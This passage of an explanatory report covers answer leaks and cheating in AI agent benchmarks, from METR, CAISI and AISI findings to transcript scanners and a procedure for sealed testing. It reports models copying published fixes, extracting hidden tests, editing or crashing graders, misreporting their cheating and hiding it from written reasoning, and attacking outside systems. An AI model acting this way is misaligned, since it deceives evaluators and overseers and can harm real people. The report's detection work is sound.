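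The comparison probably made o3's job easier, because the model could solve the problems in the runs without clues but not those in the runs with clues. METR lists this mismatch among the study's limitations. On a moderately difficult question, a model might see the answer and then write a sound derivation of it, so a reader would see no sign that it had used the leaked answer.

Emmons and colleagues at Google reached a similar conclusion with Gemini models, and Dhoot extended their work to 11 models in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026). Simple hints stated a wrong answer, while complex hints had to be decoded, for example by turning two letters into numbers, adding them, dividing by four and taking the remainder. With simple hints, GPT-5.5 chose the hinted answer without disclosing the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer without a hint.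 With complex hints, the largest such increase for any model was about 5 points. Dhoot acknowledges that the experiment can't show whether the models were unable to decode the complex hints or less willing to follow them.

Models also differ in how hard a problem must be before they need to write out their reasoning. Most models in Dhoot's study needed written reasoning to decode a hint that involved multiplying large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 didn't. A hint that one model can decode only by writing out the steps may therefore leave no trace in a stronger model's reasoning.

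Most accidental leaks are simple to use, more like the metadata tag than the Latin phrase. The note in Canedo's recipe test named the ingredients to use, and an agent that finds a Cybench flag only has to copy it. METR's strongest result doesn't cover leaks this simple, so an evaluator needs other evidence that an agent used one.

### What CAISI's reviewers found

An agent that goes looking for an answer leaves better evidence, because the harness records its commands and their output whatever the agent writes about them. CAISI had too many old transcripts to read by hand, so it built a system in which AI models review them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes what each reviewer receives:

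- A rubric with the known kinds of cheating for that benchmark, examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for anything new.
- The transcript, including the prompts, tool calls and tool outputs.
- The original score and the intended solution, such as the official code fix for a SWE-bench task or the published write-up of a hacking challenge.

Three models review each transcript. For every suspected violation, they give a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. They also mark whether the cheating led directly to success. CAISI reports detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every reported case of successful cheating.

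Giving reviewers the intended solution makes copying easier to recognise, but it can also make them suspect an agent that found the same short fix independently. The message numbers help because a person can go straight to the command that opened the solution and check whether it came before the fix. CAISI's reviewers could see the score, which Cursor withheld from its reviewer to avoid bias, so the human check matters more in CAISI's case.

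The system found few runs in which a leak led to success. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports a share of at least 0.3% on Cybench and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Grader gaming accounted for at least another 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified. These models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the 2026 tests on SWE-bench Pro found far more copying.

These averages combine models with different rates. Both SWE-bench leaks came from o3, which ran once on each of 498 tasks, so its rate was 0.4%. In one run, o3 said it would download the later change from GitHub for "a lesson". The other models that CAISI names for this test (GPT-5, o4-mini, Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528) had no confirmed cases. The Cybench figure comes from only four solutions, all by GPT-5 or o3.

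Opus 4's case is harder to judge. The model searched the repository's history and found a later commit that changed the tests for the bug it was fixing, but CAISI never saw it open the official fix. A changed test can still narrow down the answer by showing what the repaired code should do. The transcript proves that Opus 4 read the commit, but finding out whether the commit helped would require a rerun without the later history.

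CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. On SWE-bench, for example, agents edited the test files, but the scorer restored those files before grading. Such an attempt is evidence about the agent's conduct but doesn't raise its score, so a count of attempts can't be used to correct a benchmark result.

### How accurate automated reviewers are

CAISI's human checks removed false alarms from its results but didn't cover every transcript that the reviewers had passed as clean. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* measures both false alarms and missed leaks. On its scale, 0 means no leak, 1 means ambiguous evidence, 2 means a clear leak that doesn't appear to affect the validity of the result, and 3 means a leak that affected whether the agent passed.

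GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanned 1,081 transcripts, and people graded 333 of them. The researchers oversampled transcripts that the scanners had flagged, then adjusted the results to represent the whole set. A score of 2 or 3 counted as a leak.

| Scanner | Leaks it caught | Clean transcripts it passed | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | 39% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% | 62% |
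| Higher of the two scores | 75% | 80% | 37% |
| Average score, rounded down | 39% | 96% | 64% |

Even the most sensitive combination missed a quarter of the leaks, and most of its flags were wrong. The scanners could do better with more tuning, which the researchers deliberately limited. But the human graders could see the scanners' findings while they worked, which may have nudged them towards agreement and made the scanners look more accurate than they were.

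Many of the scanners' errors came from lacking information about what the benchmark allowed. The scanners flagged almost every transcript from CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, probably because finding hidden information is part of those tasks. GPT-5.4 also mistook ordinary conversation between a customer and an agent for leaked context. A scanner needs a description of what information is permitted as much as a human evaluator does.

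Some transcripts clearly showed agents using leaked answers. An agent working on a SWE-bench task opened a later commit and then submitted the same fix, including the programmer's explanatory comment word for word. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, one task was to run three scripts and report the labels on the final graph. The agent took the labels from the plotting script and never ran the analysis.

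Another agent used a piece of software's secret key without first looking for it. The key appeared in neither the prompt nor the tool outputs, so it probably came from training. The human grader and both scanners gave this a 1. A transcript can rule out the channels it records as the source of an answer, but it can't show whether the model remembered the answer or guessed it.

### Leaks that appear in few runs

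Reading a sample of transcripts works well for common leaks and badly for rare ones. Suppose a leak affects a share *q* of the runs, and a reviewer recognises it with probability *s* whenever it occurs. The chance of finding nothing in *n* transcripts is

(1 − *qs*)ⁿ

The scanners' developers recommend checking 75 transcripts by hand or about 120 with a scanner. They assume that people recognise 80% of leaks, so if 5% of runs contain a leak, the chance that a reviewer recognises none in 75 transcripts is 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%. A scanner that recognises only half of the leaks needs the larger sample to bring that chance down to about 5%.

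Those samples would be far too small to reliably detect the leaks CAISI found. If o3's 0.4% rate on SWE-bench Verified were typical, a person would have to read about 930 transcripts to have a 95% chance of recognising one, and the benchmark has only 500 tasks. At a rate of 0.1%, they would have to read about 3,700.

Scanning every transcript avoids the sampling problem but produces false alarms. If ten of 1,000 transcripts contained leaks, then at the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 would catch seven and wrongly flag about 158 clean transcripts. Sonnet 4.6 would catch four and wrongly flag about 50. People could check that many flagged transcripts only if they were short, and a single run of a long task can now contain hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

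It is also hard to measure how well a scanner catches rare leaks. A useful estimate needs about 100 confirmed examples. If one transcript in ten has a leak, people must read around 1,000 to find that many. The researchers found fewer than 100 even though they concentrated on flagged transcripts, so the GPT-5.4 scanner's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%.

Other leaks are easy to overlook because a single run looks normal. An instruction file that tells an agent how to proceed may seem like good preparation until a reviewer finds similar files in other runs, containing the answers to those tasks. Stein and colleagues' detector, which found the Terminal-Bench leaks, examines related runs together, so it may detect a pattern that a reviewer with one transcript would miss. Grouping should help most when a leak comes from the agent's design or the harness. It helps less with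 a single lucky web search, because there are no similar runs to compare it with.

AISI and CAISI have since worked with other evaluators on shared methods for reviewing transcripts. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* outlines how to prepare the logs, design a scanner and check it against examples, with repeated revisions.

### Cheating attempts in British cyber tests

In July 2026 AISI published the results of an automated search for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model must find a flag hidden in a simulated computer system. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rates from AISI's charts, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that each model had 475 runs.

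| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs per model, chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, which is about three times the standard error if the runs are independent. If a model repeated the same tasks, its runs aren't fully independent, so the ranking is somewhat uncertain.

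AISI's rates cover more than leaks. They include searching the web for a solution and probing the test software for the answer, both of which could produce a leak, but also attacks on systems outside the task, whether or not those systems contain an answer. AISI also counts attempts, so the rates include runs in which the agent gained nothing. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them.

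The monitor could also have missed attempts, so AISI treats the figures as minimums. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating that people had already found. That test is limited because the known cases may be the easiest to recognise.

AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models didn't reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted it, they often said it was permitted. AISI acknowledges that some models may have misunderstood the rules. A confused model could give a sincere answer that doesn't help an evaluator, so it makes more sense to check the recorded commands than to ask the model whether it broke the rules.

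The written reasoning was not much better at revealing cheating. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model determines how much to write before each step. GPT-5.6 Sol did write reasoning, but in 40% of cases it contained no sign of the prohibited action. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

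Some reasoning was explicit, and models occasionally considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Such passages are strong evidence, but their absence doesn't show that a run was clean, particularly for a model like Opus 4.7, which usually wrote nothing when it used a leaked answer.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

After detecting a leak, evaluators still have to decide how to score the run. METR (2026) faced this decision when measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its usual harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

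| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so GPT-5.6 Sol looks either somewhat weaker or far stronger depending on one scoring rule. The rule matters so much because only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and changing the result of a few can change the estimate a lot.

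In the formula from the first section, *b* is the accuracy on the same items without the leak. Counting the runs as failures assumes that *b* is zero, meaning the model could have solved none of those tasks honestly, while counting successful cheating as success assumes that *b* is one. Both assumptions are probably wrong, because agents on SWE-bench Pro could have solved at least half of the tasks whose fixes they copied, though METR's tasks may be harder to solve without help.

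Discarding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Better detection wouldn't solve this, because even a perfect record of the cheating wouldn't include an honest attempt at the same task.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

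## What the cases share, and a procedure for checking a capability claim

Almost all of these leaks were accidental, and people usually noticed them only after the results were in. The table compares the main cases by where the cue came from, how it was discovered, and how the score changed once the cue was removed or no longer pointed to the answer.

| Case | Cue | Channel | Who put it there | How it came to light | Control | Change in score |
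|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever Hans | Jerk of the head | Sight of the questioner | Questioners, unknowingly | Blind trials, then close watching | Questioner doesn't know the answer | 97% to 8% |
| Scent dogs in a church | Red paper | Handler's beliefs | Experimenters, on purpose | Planned experiment | No scent in any room | 225 alerts, where 0 was correct |
| KDD Cup 2008 | Patient number | Data file | Organisers, by merging sources | Contestants' look at the data | Model without the numbers | About 1,100 healthy patients listed before an error, down to about 200 |
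| Chest X-rays | Marks of the hospital | Image | Hospital equipment | Network trained to name the hospital | Equal pneumonia rates | AUC 0.899 to 0.739 |
| AI-image detectors | File format and size | Image file | Dataset builders | Compressing the images | Same format, similar sizes | Down 7 points on a matching generator, up 11 or 12 on average |
| SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max (Jain) | Published fix | Repository and web | Benchmark builders, public websites | AI audit of transcripts | History and network closed | 87.1% to 73.0% |
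| SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 (Gupta and colleagues) | Later commits | Repository | Benchmark builders | Paired rerun | Later history removed | 57.5% to 50.6% |
| BrowseComp, Agents-A1 (Pang and colleagues) | Copies of the test | Web | Other web users | Check of search records | Queries, links and pages blocked | Down 5.1 points |
| ForgeCode on Terminal-Bench | Solutions in AGENTS.md | Instruction file | The agent, by downloading them | Detector comparing transcripts | Different harness | 81.8% to about 71.7% |
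| Cybench | Flag | Configuration file | Whoever prepared the task | AI review of transcripts | File corrected | Not measured |
| Recipe agents (Canedo) | Author's notes | Prompt | Experimenter | Disappointing result | Notes removed | Not measured |
| Self-correction, GPT-3.5 | Review only after wrong answers | Conversation | Researchers' harness | Later study of the method | First answer only | 89.7% to 75.8% |

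The last column mixes several scales, and some of the drops have other causes, such as the change of harness in ForgeCode's case. Still, the size of a drop depends on the subject's own ability as well as on the cue. Hans lost nearly all his accuracy because he had no other way to get the answer, while Opus 4.8 could solve most of the tasks whose fixes it had copied.

### Agents that go looking for the answer

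Hans could respond only to people he could see, and an X-ray classifier gets a fixed set of pixels. In principle, a tester can list everything that reaches either one. An agent with a browser or a command line, however, chooses much of its own input.

AISI describes an extreme example from a cyber test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on a service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. Nothing leaked, but a list of the files in the task folder would not have included that route.

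Closing one channel is therefore less conclusive than it was with Hans, because an agent may try another. A clean result for one model is also weak evidence about the next. NIST mentions research from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic that used impossible versions of common benchmarks, so any success had to be cheating. The research found that more capable models generally cheated more, while AISI found no clear trend with capability in its own tests. Both results cover more than answer leaks, but they suggest checking each new model instead of guessing from its capability.

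Transcripts can show an agent's searches, but a cue already in the prompt or the image may leave no trace in them. A full check therefore also includes direct tests for cues, in roughly the following order.

### 1. State the claim and the permitted information

The claim should name the skill and the resources the model may use. For example, a claim about coding could say that the model can repair a bug in an unfamiliar project using the project's files, its history up to the bug report and public documentation, but no later version of the project.

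The model needs the same rules in its prompt. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends stating all the rules that the evaluators will enforce, and no others. CAISI's own prompts had been too loose on Cybench, where they didn't forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs. They had been too strict on CVE-Bench, where the agent must exploit a known software flaw. Those prompts forbade looking up any further details, although CAISI considered it reasonable for an agent to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. The new rule allows the source code but not published analyses or exploits.

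If a rule is ambiguous, one model may read it strictly and another loosely, and the scores will partly reflect that difference. Writing clear rules takes a few hours, and CAISI found that they also reduced false alarms from its AI reviewers. But a model can ignore a rule, so somebody still has to enforce it.

Benchmark developers could save evaluators some of this work by documenting their preferred settings. SWE-bench Verified's documentation didn't clearly specify a preferred setting for internet access, so CAISI learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that it had been running the benchmark with access while others ran it without.

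### 2. List and scan everything the model can see

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract values from technical datasheets, reports two answer leaks. The test harness copied the whole record for each question into the prompt, including the source page, the passage with the answer, the value itself and the allowed error. The question writers had also paraphrased many answers in a description field. A code review found both leaks late in development, and the researchers reran all the tests.

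They also used the repository's history to check that every file behind their results dated from after the fix. This is useful because results from before a fix can easily remain in an old spreadsheet.

The scan should cover the exact text that the harness sends, the files the agent can open and the tool outputs from a trial run. *AppSci-Bench* allows no scored run, by an agent or a human, until its developers have closed every confirmed leak. Running the scan takes almost no effort, so most of the work is in reading the hits.

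Removing every task with a hit can also leave a smaller and different set of tasks. Yang and colleagues tested whether models could tell which source file a bug report concerned, using 199 reports from SWE-bench Verified and 199 similar ones from outside it. In 63 of the benchmark reports and 57 of the others, the text included at least one correct file name or path. Dropping every pair in which either report named the file removed 98 of the 199 pairs. The remaining benchmark reports were also much shorter than those removed (172 words against 328), so the cleaned results describe a different kind of task. If the claim were about fixing bugs in ordinary work, those file names could stay, since real users often include them.

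A more aggressive check is to have an AI agent attack the test. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe BenchJack, a system that does this in three stages:

1. It reads the benchmark's code to learn how the scoring works and where the agent's output reaches the scorer.
2. It looks for eight kinds of flaw, one of which is an answer within the agent's reach.
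3. It writes a program that tries to get the highest score without doing the tasks, runs it and improves it.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. Many of the flaws let a model game the grader, but some are answer leaks. For example, NetArena, a benchmark on managing computer networks, had all 5,000 questions and answers for one of its applications in its public code repository. Because BenchJack studied the scoring code first, its results show what a model could exploit but not that earlier models did so.

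BenchJack's checklist turns the eight flaws into 30 yes-or-no questions. For answer leaks, the main items are to keep reference answers out of the agent's files, run the scorer outside the agent's workspace, and allow internet access only to the sites the task needs. One of the easiest checks is to submit an empty answer to every task. If an empty answer scores above zero, that task's scorer is faulty.

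Repairs worked well only on benchmarks with a sound basic design. On four of these, repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. On several others, the repair stopped the original attack but BenchJack soon found a new one, sometimes because the agent and the scorer shared a workspace. A developer should give the agent and the scorer separate workspaces before fixing individual flaws.

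### 3. Use neutral names and fresh sessions

An evaluator can give files random names and save them all in the same format, so that neither the names nor the format reveals the answer. In a software project, the original names are part of the material, and changing them could make the task harder for reasons unrelated to any leak, so only the names that evaluators added need to change.

Each attempt should start in a new session with memory switched off and no files from earlier attempts. If the test includes follow-up questions, the program should send the same ones whether the answer was right or wrong. These precautions take little work. A neutral filename would have removed the doubt about o3 and the beach in Cape Verde, and clearing the agent's memory would have kept stored solutions out of the USACO prompts.

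### 4. Run a cue-only baseline

The medical tests with the image withheld were one kind of cue-only baseline. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can instead remove the question and leave only the options.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, used an even simpler test-taker. They trained classifiers that mostly just counted words and pairs of words in the prompts of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Such a program can't reason about law or physical space, so if it predicts the right answers, the wording must be giving them away. They measured its success with Cohen's kappa:

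κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

This measure is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. It exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks and 0.6 on two, one about spatial reasoning and the other about corporate lobbying.

Pacchiardi and colleagues then found that language models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Writer did slightly better on the questions that the classifiers had got right. They call this result inconclusive because those questions may have been easier.

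Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone.

| Benchmark | Options only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
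| MMMU-Pro (image also withheld) | 51% | 10% |

MMLU-Pro was meant to be a harder version of MMLU, with ten options per question instead of four. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, which seem to have made the right one easier to spot. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's options. The trained score measures how much the options reveal about the right answer, and the untrained score is closer to what an ordinary model would notice.

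Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches the reference. This grading method agreed with human graders far better than multiple-choice scoring did and cost no more to run. It works only for questions that have a specific answer without the options, so some questions need to be rewritten or dropped.

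A high cue-only score doesn't always mean that the questions are bad. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the options without the questions. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers read 180 explanations from three of the models. In some, the model used a superficial strategy, such as picking the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. In others, the model guessed the question from the options. Its guess matched the real question 83% of the time when its answer was right and 9% of the time when its answer was wrong.

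Reconstructing a question takes knowledge, unlike spotting an odd option, but it doesn't show that the model could have answered without the options. The model's explanations may also be incomplete, as they were in other experiments with hints. It is therefore worth reading the flagged questions before deleting them. *BenchMarker* (2026) flags a question only if at least two of three models can answer it from the options alone, which makes the list depend less on any single model.

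The baseline needs to be compared with chance. Suppose a model receives only the answer options for 200 four-option questions and gets 68 right. Guessing would give 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 6.12. A score of 68 is (68 − 50) / 6.12 = 2.9 standard deviations above chance, and a guesser would score at least that high only about three times in a thousand.

The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the effect is small. Kappa is (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.12, as if the model could identify 12% of the answers from the options and guessed the rest. The calculation assumes that the right answer is equally likely to be in any position. If option C were right 34% of the time, always choosing C would also get 68 questions right, and shuffling the options would remove that advantage.

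A model can also learn the answer to one question from related questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trains a model on part of a visual test, without the images, and scores it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, which asks about spatial layouts, one model scored 43.0. Its score fell to 38.8 when all the questions about a scene were kept in the same part, because it could no longer use what it learned from one question about a scene to answer another. The paper also warns that a low score is only a lower bound, since a better model may find patterns that the first one missed, and that deleting questions can create new patterns. The baseline therefore needs repeating after every clean-up.

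### 5. Run the test sealed

The same model should do the same tasks in the open run and the sealed run. *Position* explains why with an example from animal research, where experimenters prefer to test one dog under both conditions because two dogs may differ in how much they salivate or how fast they learn.

CAISI decided what to block by reading transcripts to see what agents had used the internet for. Agents mostly installed software, but in cyber tests they also consulted documentation and, for cryptography, a public database of factored numbers. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, and lets agents in cyber tests install packages and visit an approved list of sites. Checking transcripts is better than guessing because it shows which legitimate uses blocking access would prevent.

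A list of approved websites is safer than a blocklist. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a harness that hides the repository's history until scoring and blocks five GitHub addresses. A model could still reach a copy of the code on any other website, and the Center warns that its fixes may not be complete.

*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports a 21.48-point gap between the model GLM-5.2's scores on an ordinary harness and on one that blocks such shortcuts. It also notes that copying a fix uses far less text than writing one, so cost estimates from runs that allow copying will be too low for real work.

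Adding a full sealed run roughly doubles the computing required, and confirming a small drop in score may take several repeats. If a model scores about 80% on 500 tasks, two independent runs can differ by up to five points by chance. Comparing the runs task by task reduces this noise, since many tasks usually come out the same way both times.

Evaluators can save money by rerunning only the successes that look suspicious. But some successes are lucky, so any group of them will have a slightly lower success rate when rerun, even with no leak. To estimate how much of the drop is due to luck, evaluators can also rerun a similar number of unsuspicious successes, matched for difficulty if possible.

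### 6. Swap the cue

A sealed run measures the effect of closing a channel, but that channel may have carried legitimate help as well as the leaked answer. To find out whether the model follows a particular cue, the evaluator can change the cue to point to a wrong answer.

Let *c* be the share of items on which the model gives the falsely cued answer, and *g* the share on which it gives that same answer with no cue. Suppose the model follows the cue on a share *f* of the items and otherwise behaves as if the cue weren't there. Then *c* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*g*, which gives

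*f* = (*c* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

If *c* is 31% and *g* is 7%, then *f* is 0.24 / 0.93, or about 26%. With 200 separate items in each condition, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The cue has no effect on items where the model doesn't follow it. A warning sign that made the model avoid the cued answer would break this.
- The model is no more likely to follow the cue on items where it would have chosen that answer anyway.
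- The two conditions differ only in the cue, with fresh sessions and the same items or a random split.
- The model follows false cues as often as true ones. This is the least safe assumption, because a capable model may recognise a bad answer, as o3 did with the coordinates in Bangkok. In that case, *f* understates how much the model uses a correct cue.

The inflation of the score is smaller than the 26%, because the model could have solved some of those items without help. If it would get 60% of the items right unaided, and follows the cue equally often on easy and hard items, a correct cue on every item would add 0.26 × 0.40, or about 10 points. Models probably rely on cues more when a question is hard, which would make the real figure higher.

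Most of the effort goes into writing believable false cues. Changing a letter in an answer key is easy, but writing a convincing wrong version of a software fix takes a programmer's time.

### 7. Review the transcripts

CAISI suggests starting with AI reviewers that flag too much, such as every internet search or every success that differs from the intended solution. People then sort the reports and tighten the reviewers' instructions. Cases where AI reviewers disagree are especially useful because they often reveal an unclear rule. CAISI also recommends saving the human judgments so that evaluators can test later versions of the reviewer against them.

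The same review should look for grader gaming. Hamin and Edelman report their highest rate of successful cheating on CVE-Bench, where in at least 4.8% of runs agents crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw. No answer leaked in those runs, so blocking leaks through the network wouldn't have changed the result.

Suppose the reviewers read 500 runs and find no leak. If a share *q* of all runs had a leak and the reviewers never missed one, the chance of this result would be (1 − *q*)⁵⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.6%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.6% of runs had a leak. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the same limit.

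But reviewers miss some leaks. The detector that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used on search agents caught about 83% of them. At that rate, the bound rises from 0.6% to about 0.7% (0.6% / 0.83). With a scanner that catches 70%, as GPT-5.4 did in the tests of automated reviewers, the bound is almost 0.9%.

A leak in 0.7% of runs can raise the score by at most 0.7 points, even if the model would have failed all of those tasks without it. This can be ignored when two models are five points apart, but not when they are half a point apart.

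The bound applies only to the same model, prompt and harness, and only if the runs are independent. If the 500 runs are five attempts at each of 100 tasks, and leaks come from particular tasks, the effective sample size is closer to 100 and the bound is about 3%. The bound also covers only leaks that the reviewers could have recognised, so the scan and the swapped-cue test are still necessary.

### 8. Report the open and sealed scores with the set-up

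A published result should include the open score, the sealed score, the difference between them and the conditions of each test. The harness and the time limit can affect a score more than the leak does. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that switching the harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the same OpenAI model, lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Giving the agent a larger budget closed the gap. Comparing an open score from one harness with a sealed score from another therefore can't show how much a leak raised the score.

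The report should also give the exact model and effort setting, the rules in the prompt, the sites the model could access, the number of runs and how the evaluators treated runs with a leak. CAISI also encourages publishing the transcripts. SWE-bench's public logs let outsiders measure the effect of the history leak after it was discovered. If the test is private, publishing a representative sample of transcripts can help while keeping the remaining tasks secret. CAISI suggests sharing solution files only on request, since reviewers need them but a public copy could leak the answers in later tests.

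### Do sealed tests understate real ability?

Programmers read documentation, search forums and look at other people's code. A model that can't do any of this in a sealed test may perform worse than it would at work. CAISI accepts that full internet access is sometimes necessary, or the most realistic way to find the upper limit of a model's ability.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't justify using the open score instead, because fixes for old bugs have already been published, which is rarely true of the bugs people need fixed. The open score includes both the legitimate help and the leak, while the sealed score may exclude both. If searching never hurts, the model's ability to fix a new bug with web access lies between the two scores. For Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, that means between 73.0% and 87.1%, leaving aside anything it remembered from training and the effect of faulty tasks.

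Searching doesn't always help, though. In the LiveBrowseComp study, models did worse with a search tool that found no supporting evidence than with no tools at all. The range is still a reasonable starting point. An evaluator can narrow it by adding back documentation and older code, or by testing the model on new private tasks with the web open.

Which end of the range matters more depends on the decision. Someone choosing a model for new software, or measuring progress between two versions, should give more weight to the sealed score. An institute that wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack should worry more about a score that is too low. AISI therefore gives models open internet access and disables some safety filters during its tests.

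That choice also has drawbacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber test in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during the test on 28 July 2026.
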